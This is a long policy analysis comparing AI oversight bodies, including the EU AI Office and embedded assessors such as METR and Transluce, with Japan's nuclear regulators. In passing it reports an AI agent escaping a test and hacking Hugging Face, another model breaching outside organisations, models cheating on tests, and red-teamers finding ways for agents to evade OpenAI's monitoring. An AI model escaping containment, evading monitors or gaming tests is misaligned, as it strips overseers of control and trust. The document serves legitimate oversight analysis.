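The powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and national authorities supervise most of those. Only the Commission enforces the part on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (EU Reporter, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply*, 2025). Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

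Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Unlike a reactor, such a model doesn't need a licence, but its developer must notify the Commission of it, evaluate it, and assess and reduce its risks. These include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of human control.

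These duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

### Documents, tests, orders and fines

The Office can start by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

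A developer that refuses can be fined, as can one that breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information or denies access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts this maximum at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It also gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but the official text does not.

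The Office's testing power looks strong under the procedure rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask for the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see how they test the model. If the Office ran its own tests, a developer would find it harder to hide bad results the way Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka.

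The same rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest any of these AI bodies comes to the NRA's power to keep a reactor closed. But the burden of proof is on the Commission, whereas Japan Atomic Power had to show that its own site was safe.

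### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns them into more specific commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

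Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show this another way. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. It also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

This gives companies a good reason to sign, but it could also recreate part of Japan's "convoy system", with developers citing the Code as a reason to do nothing more. The leading developers helped prepare the Code, just as the power companies helped prepare Japan's standards. The difference is that the Office can test whether a model is as safe as the signatory claims in its paperwork. If it seldom does so, the extra trust given to signatories will be based mostly on their having signed the Code.

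### Who can direct the Office

The Office scores badly on the first of the five questions. References to the Office in the Act legally mean the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Office is a directorate in the Commission's digital policy department, under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for "technological sovereignty". Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

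The Office has to promote AI as well as regulate it, whereas even NISA had no promotional duties of its own. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include both investigating developers and helping European businesses adopt AI and become more competitive. Only two of the Office's six units, those for regulation and for AI safety, work mainly on the AI Act, and they had 72 of its 145 staff in July 2026.

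The Office's position is better than this suggests, for two reasons. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, so no national minister can do to the Office what Burnham did to the British institute. The Office also promotes European industry but mostly regulates American companies. Its promotional role might therefore make it too lenient towards Mistral, which is French, but gives it less reason to protect OpenAI.

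Pressure over trade may be a bigger problem. When the Commission said in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The commissioners who decide on AI fines also have to consider tariffs. They went ahead with the Google decision, which is some evidence of independence in practice. But a dispute over a frontier model could matter far more to the US government.

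### Staff and skill

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July a Commission official put the number at 38, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36. So the unit has at least about 20 technical staff, and perhaps nearly 40. This is a small team for overseeing the world's leading AI developers.

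The Office also took a long time to find leaders. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that its safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025. The Office announced its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, three days before the enforcement powers began. Abate's job covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing.

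The Commission hopes to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers contracts of one year at first and six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, which excludes many people who have built or tested frontier models. Six years is longer than most officials stayed at NISA, but the Office will keep losing people who have learned the job.

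The Office can also appoint outside experts to test models. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't ban such contracts, probably because a ban would leave few qualified people. Even so, the Commission chooses these experts, whereas under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor.

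### What the public can see

The Commission can publish a finding without the developer's consent, but the Office can't publish one against the Commission's wishes. The procedure rules include extensive protections for business secrets but no provisions on publishing test results. If the Office found a model dangerous, the public might learn of it only when the developer was fined or the model withdrawn. Britain's institute has far less power, but it has told the public more about what particular models can do.

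Nobody conducts anything like an IAEA peer review of the Office. The Office belongs to the same international network of testers as the British and American bodies, which helps it compare methods. The Commission must regularly evaluate the Act and report to the Parliament and the member states, but it is then evaluating a law that it enforces itself.

### Who could restrain or push the Office

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model. This may be the most useful safeguard in the Act, because it lets people outside the Commission put a warning on record. NISA's officials could take no action on the American B.5.b measures for years partly because no outsider could formally ask what they were doing about them. But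 the Commission selects the panel's members and can decide not to act on an alert. An alert would be harder to ignore if the panel could publish it.

The European Parliament can ask questions, hold hearings and, together with the member states, set the budget. It got the Office's staff numbers this way. In May 2026 members of one committee complained that EU rules were inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, later objected that the EU had learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems (Gao 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but it is very unlikely to do so over one AI model.

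The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This mostly protects companies from an overly harsh regulator, because a member of the public would find it very hard to sue the Commission for failing to impose a fine. The European Ombudsman partly fills this gap by investigating complaints about poor administration, such as a refusal to release documents, but can only make recommendations.

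National authorities are a weaker check, since they have no power over general-purpose models. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their contact points. The Commission's list had only eight of the 27 in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026).

### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. On September 1 the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, a step it takes before deciding whether to investigate formally.

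The Office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's accidents. During a test, an OpenAI agent had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. The Office considered the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient, so it asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That is a good sign, since NISA often accepted what it was given.

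Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these accidents. It applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer might argue that a model it is still testing isn't on the market. If the courts agreed, the Office would have little power over models during the tests in which these accidents happened.

On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had announced no fines or recalls. The Commission's first cases under its law on large online platforms also produced no fines in their first year, so this doesn't yet show weakness. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice". Such talks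 can settle a problem quickly, but they can also delay a decision, and outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

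The amendments left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also made the Office responsible for supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Like NISA, the Office could fall behind on its most important work if complaints about chatbots take up the time of people who should be testing frontier models.

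### The case for a separate agency

Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, had pushed hard for an EU-level agency or office for AI, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). The argument for an agency is that it could have its own budget, a director with a fixed term and no duty to promote AI. Commissioners who worry about tariffs or European start-ups would not decide its cases.

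The usual argument against a separate agency is that it would be slow to set up and short of experts. The Commission proposed the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, for example, but the authority will not start supervising financial firms directly until 2028. The AI Office opened about four months after the Commission decided to create it. Even with the Commission's backing, the Office took 18 months to find a head of AI safety, and a second body would compete for the same few people. EU case law also limits how much discretion an agency can have, though the EU's securities regulator already fines credit-rating agencies.

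These were good reasons to put the Office inside the Commission in 2024, but they are weaker reasons to keep it there. The Office could keep enforcing the Act while the EU set up a separate agency, then transfer its safety and regulation units, much as Japan moved NISA's staff to the NRA. The staff would bring some old habits, but the agency would have experts from the start. In the meantime, the Commission could move the promotional units out of the Office without a new law. The commissioners would still make the final decisions, but the staff who examine models would no longer share a director with those who encourage businesses to use AI.

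## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Officials at the European AI Office can demand the same access to a model that its developer's staff have. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave part of that access to private assessors, who work in the companies' offices and on their equipment. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But most outside testers saw only the model, whereas the new assessors can also read internal records and talk to the people who trained it.

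### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. He compared these evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. The team has six members and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

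Anthropic says it uses an outside assessor because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. The assessor sees the evidence and reports its conclusions to the public. The public then has to trust the assessor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the assessor is freer to report bad news than the company is.

METR took no money from Anthropic for its main assessment there, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays Accenture, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that Anthropic is right.

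### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four assessors, each with a limited task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work.

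Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. They are much tighter than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
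| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None for its main assessment; free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Company's power over the report | Redactions but no veto | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because several of the accidents in the summer of 2026 happened during testing, and the public could miss a warning of the next accident if it involves an unreleased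 model.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer's remark that nobody had read the monitoring alerts for a month might never reach the public in that form.

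OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor.

In return, the assessors can disclose how the company restricted their access and their reports. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They only partly solve the problem of publication, because readers can learn that a report was censored but not what was removed.

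### METR's test of Anthropic's claims

That November, for example, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because models could improve faster than people can learn to control them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this acceleration.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, use of AI and benchmark scores. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

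Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

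METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". These redactions are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announced power to make only "narrow" ones, but METR's work began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. The notice says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

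METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

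METR was right about this. The public sentence may have been literally true, but nobody can measure this precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and most readers would have assumed the figure was well below 2. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

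So Anthropic moved toward METR's position but did not concede that METR was right about July. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

This is better evidence of independence in practice than most AI bodies can offer, and it followed an earlier disagreement of the same kind. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the company's model was for research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said the report's evidence was inadequate, and advised people to read its original review instead of a later one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections.

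In both cases, though, METR accepted that the risk was low, which was the most commercially important conclusion. In May, it relied partly on its own tests of the model. A harder test would come if METR thought a finished model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed.

### What an outside reader could verify

A reader with enough money could roughly check whether scores have risen faster since October 2025 by running public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models. The results would not show how much of the speed-up AI caused, because the evidence for that includes interviews and internal records. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently.

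Readers can't judge whether the redactions were necessary, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Nobody can repeat METR's assessment without Anthropic's permission.

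Even so, a company would find it harder to select favourable evidence, as Chubu did at Hamaoka, if METR's staff were working inside it. They can look at records that the company hasn't prepared for them and ask engineers about the runs it left out.

Because readers can't check most of the evidence, they have to consider who the assessors are. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that it doesn't cover recent jobs or pending offers. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and METR could still truthfully answer "no".

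Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR didn't hide it. But disclosing a conflict helps less than usual when readers can't see the evidence they need to judge whether the evaluator was too lenient with the company. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years, and an AI evaluator could easily do the same.

Goodfire's case is more complicated. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the price shows how much an assessor could gain from a company it examines.

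### Why hosted assessors may know more than governments

Assessors working inside a company can find things that officials outside it would not know to ask about. For three weeks in 2026, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR (October 2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began, which a government tester who received only a finished model could hardly have discovered. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

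The assessors can also afford to hire skilled staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, far more than the American government's testing center had for 2024. Governments also draw on this expertise, as METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

Hosting assessors also suits companies that worry about leaks, because their secrets can stay on company equipment. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

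### Access that a company can withdraw

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

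The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison work for the government, and a bank can't send them home. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives another model for the AI assessors, the resident inspectors whom the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, stations at nuclear plants. They also work for the government, and a plant's owner can't send them home. American rules require the owner to give them free office space and immediate access to the plant. An AI assessor may have a similar desk, but only for as long as the company allows it.

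Anthropic has publicly promised METR ongoing access, so throwing METR out would embarrass the company. A company can more easily narrow the access it offers next time. Altman promised employee-level access in September, but two months later Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers told NPR the programme fell far short of the promise. They had no way to make OpenAI keep its word. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, so it will be writing its first report while still seeking that access from the company.

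METR's record suggests that assessors can resist this pressure. It criticised Anthropic in May and got more access in October. But the companies chose METR knowing how it behaves, and they could choose a more agreeable assessor if its findings prevented a product launch.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Private inspection has worked well in at least one dangerous industry. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The institute shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities but not with the public, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the government also tightened its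 rules then, so the whole decline can't be credited to the institute.

Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute succeeded partly because the utilities knew an accident at any plant could ruin them all, as the title suggests. He also credits the NRC, because a utility that ignored the institute risked trouble with a regulator that could close its plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the difference this made. The institute criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect until the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

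Similar reviews seem to have done less good in Japan. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry modelled partly on the American institute, had reviewed TEPCO before the Fukushima accident, but the company was still badly prepared for it. Japanese utilities had much less reason to fear their regulator, NISA, than American utilities had to fear the NRC. That doesn't prove that NISA's weakness made the reviews less effective, and reviews can also fail under a strong regulator. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the NRC had prevented.

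AI companies would also find it harder to copy the openness among the institute's members. American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by showing one another their mistakes. AI companies compete directly, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to keep it from rivals.

The institute's reports are secret too, but the NRC can read them, so a public body knows what the inspectors found. The full version of Transluce's report will go to a committee of OpenAI's foundation. The European AI Office could probably demand some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, because Anthropic sells its models in Europe. The testing center in the US Commerce Department could only ask for it.

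## How far the comparison between nuclear and AI regulation holds

None of the AI bodies has everything Japan gave its nuclear regulator in 2012, and most lack powers that even NISA had. The table compares them on the five questions that apply to any safety body.

| Body | Who can direct it or end its work | Evidence and skill | What it can compel | What it can publish | Who compares its rules with others' |
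|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA (2001–2012) | METI | Staff who soon moved on; companies' data | Inspections and repairs | Little in practice | IAEA, once |
| NRA (since 2012) | No minister can instruct it | Own experts; companies' data | Can keep reactors closed | Its own decisions | IAEA, repeatedly |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Strong; designs its own tests | Nothing | A great deal, but no legal right | Network of government testers |
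| Japan's AI Safety Institute | An agency under METI | Companies' information | Nothing | No legal right | Same network |
| US center in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Skilled but small | Nothing | No legal right | Same network |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company that hires them | Not yet known | Nothing | Reports go to the board | Nobody |
| European AI Office | European Commission | About 40 safety staff; can run its own tests | Documents, access, recalls and fines | Only with the Commission's agreement | Same network |
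| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can end its access | Strong; sees internal records | Nothing | Its reports, after redactions | Nobody |

NISA had more power to compel companies than any AI body except the European Office, and it failed because it rarely used that power against the companies' wishes. Giving the AI bodies more power would therefore not be enough to keep them from failing the same way. They publish more than NISA did, but the two that tell the public most, Britain's institute and METR, can't order a company to do anything. Only the NRA is formally independent, and Chubu Electric still deceived it for years.

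### What other researchers take from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern the first atomic bombs, arms races or treaties. A smaller, fairly new group examines domestic safety regulation, which is the closer comparison.

The proposals in this group would require developers to show in advance that risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators must. Several would set up a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some would have it follow a model from development through to release. Some would let private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, but leave the tests that matter most for safety to a public body. Others would borrow from nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator pay for an accident and carry insurance.

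Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. The group may be optimistic partly because it takes its models from agencies with good reputations, such as the American nuclear and aviation regulators. Japan had some of the recommended features before 2011. Its plants needed licences, and a 1961 law made operators liable for nuclear damage without limit, but that liability did not lead TEPCO to build a higher seawall.

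*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) does draw on the Japanese failure, citing research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the old regulatory system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues fear the same with AI models that companies use internally, where regulators can't see them. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs fit this worry, although nothing suggests that the company deliberately avoided the knowledge.

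Hatz's review includes familiar cautions about the comparison: AI is software, it changes faster than nuclear technology did, private companies dominate it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. There is also only one nuclear history, so nobody can observe how it would have gone with a different regulator. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

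That is a good defence of borrowing ideas, but it doesn't support predictions, such as that AI regulators that lack independence will lose public trust the way NISA did. Such a prediction requires the causes to be alike in both fields, and there are at least four reasons to doubt that they are.

### What an AI regulator could fall behind

Much of the case against Japan's old regulators rests on comparing their rules with written rules from elsewhere. An inquiry could compare Japan's blackout rule with the American one, or its evacuation zones with the IAEA's, and the gap was easy to see. AI has several texts that might serve as a standard for this kind of comparison, but none does so well yet.

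The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but it is a regional document, and Meta refused to sign it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can earn a certificate for its policies and procedures even if its model is dangerous. TEPCO's industry peers made a similar mistake in 2010, when they gave its safety culture top marks partly because it had its principles in writing.

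The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence on risks and deliberately recommends no policies, so no regulator can violate it. But if a regulator ignored a danger the report describes and an accident followed, the regulator would have to explain why. The companies' own safety frameworks go into more detail about frontier models, but each company writes its own and decides when it has crossed a threshold. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact may provide a common text if the G20 countries agree on it in 2027.

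For now, an AI regulator can fall behind without anyone being able to tell by how much. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations determines which models get extra scrutiny but doesn't specify how safe they have to be.

This weakens the comparison less than it might seem. Japan had no duty to follow the IAEA's standards, and its rules on blackouts first fell behind those of the United States, not an international rule. Countries can already fall behind one another on AI in the same way. For example, the EU can demand access to a model, but Britain can't.

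Courts could provide another benchmark. Kierans and colleagues explain that American judges assess negligence by what was reasonable, not just what was usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A voluntary AI standard might count in court against a company that didn't meet it, even if no regulator had adopted the standard.

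An international agency would take much longer to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish, and proposes that countries first regulate large training runs themselves, with an international body later harmonising and monitoring their rules. Many of the works that Hatz reviewed express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, partly because software is harder to track than uranium. This is a strong objection to international inspection of AI companies but a weak one to peer review, because visiting regulators would read a country's rules and question its officials without needing to find hidden computers.

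### How quickly rules go out of date

An IAEA safety standard, such as the 2009 guide on severe accidents, took about two to three years to write.

AI can change a great deal within months. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic published both. Just over four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding their methods because they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. If a regulator spent three years on a rule about this, hardly anyone would still be using the models it covered by the time it was finished.

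But the speed of AI development also makes old mistakes easier to correct. Japan's reactors ran for decades, so a weak design rule from 1977 was still affecting them in 2011, and the utilities fought requirements to upgrade existing reactors to newer standards. AI companies replace their models often and can quickly change the safeguards on models they host, as OpenAI did when it fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, because no regulator can recall every copy.

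AI rules will probably become outdated faster than Japan's nuclear rules did, but cost less to update. Some rules should also last longer than others, especially those requiring safeguards that are useful whatever has gone wrong. Portable pumps are one such safeguard at a nuclear plant, and a reliable way to shut down an AI system would be another.

### Who has the knowledge

Governments built many of the first reactors and ran large nuclear laboratories, so a regulator could hire experts who had never worked for a power company. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, and most of them did so at a handful of companies. This makes capture by ignorance, in which a regulator defers to companies because it knows less than they do, a bigger danger in AI than in nuclear power.

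Nuclear and AI regulation differ less in where the evidence comes from. Like an AI developer, a nuclear operator controls most of what its regulator sees. For example, Japan Atomic Power drilled the rock samples at Tsuruga, and Chubu Electric chose the earthquake simulations at Hamaoka.

AI testers even have an advantage here. Nobody could test Fukushima Daiichi with a real tsunami, but a tester with access to a model can run thousands of experiments on it, including ones the company never thought of. The results still need careful interpretation because models sometimes cheat on tests, a problem that doesn't arise with geological evidence.

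### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Japan's regulators lost trust partly by keeping things from the public. Openness might help an AI regulator avoid the same loss, but the discoveries in cryptography show why it can't always be open.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They told both the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, and the center in the Commerce Department. The government asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

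The matter stayed private from the summer until December 2, when the NSA urged faster adoption of "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the weaknesses existed but said they were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

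Withholding the methods was surely right, but withholding the dates keeps outsiders from judging whether the companies and the government warned people promptly. The companies did reveal that they are moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, which is more informative than their reassurance.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the prize-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history in Hatz's review supports her. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the first atomic bomb project, and one of the works reviewed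 concludes that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate.

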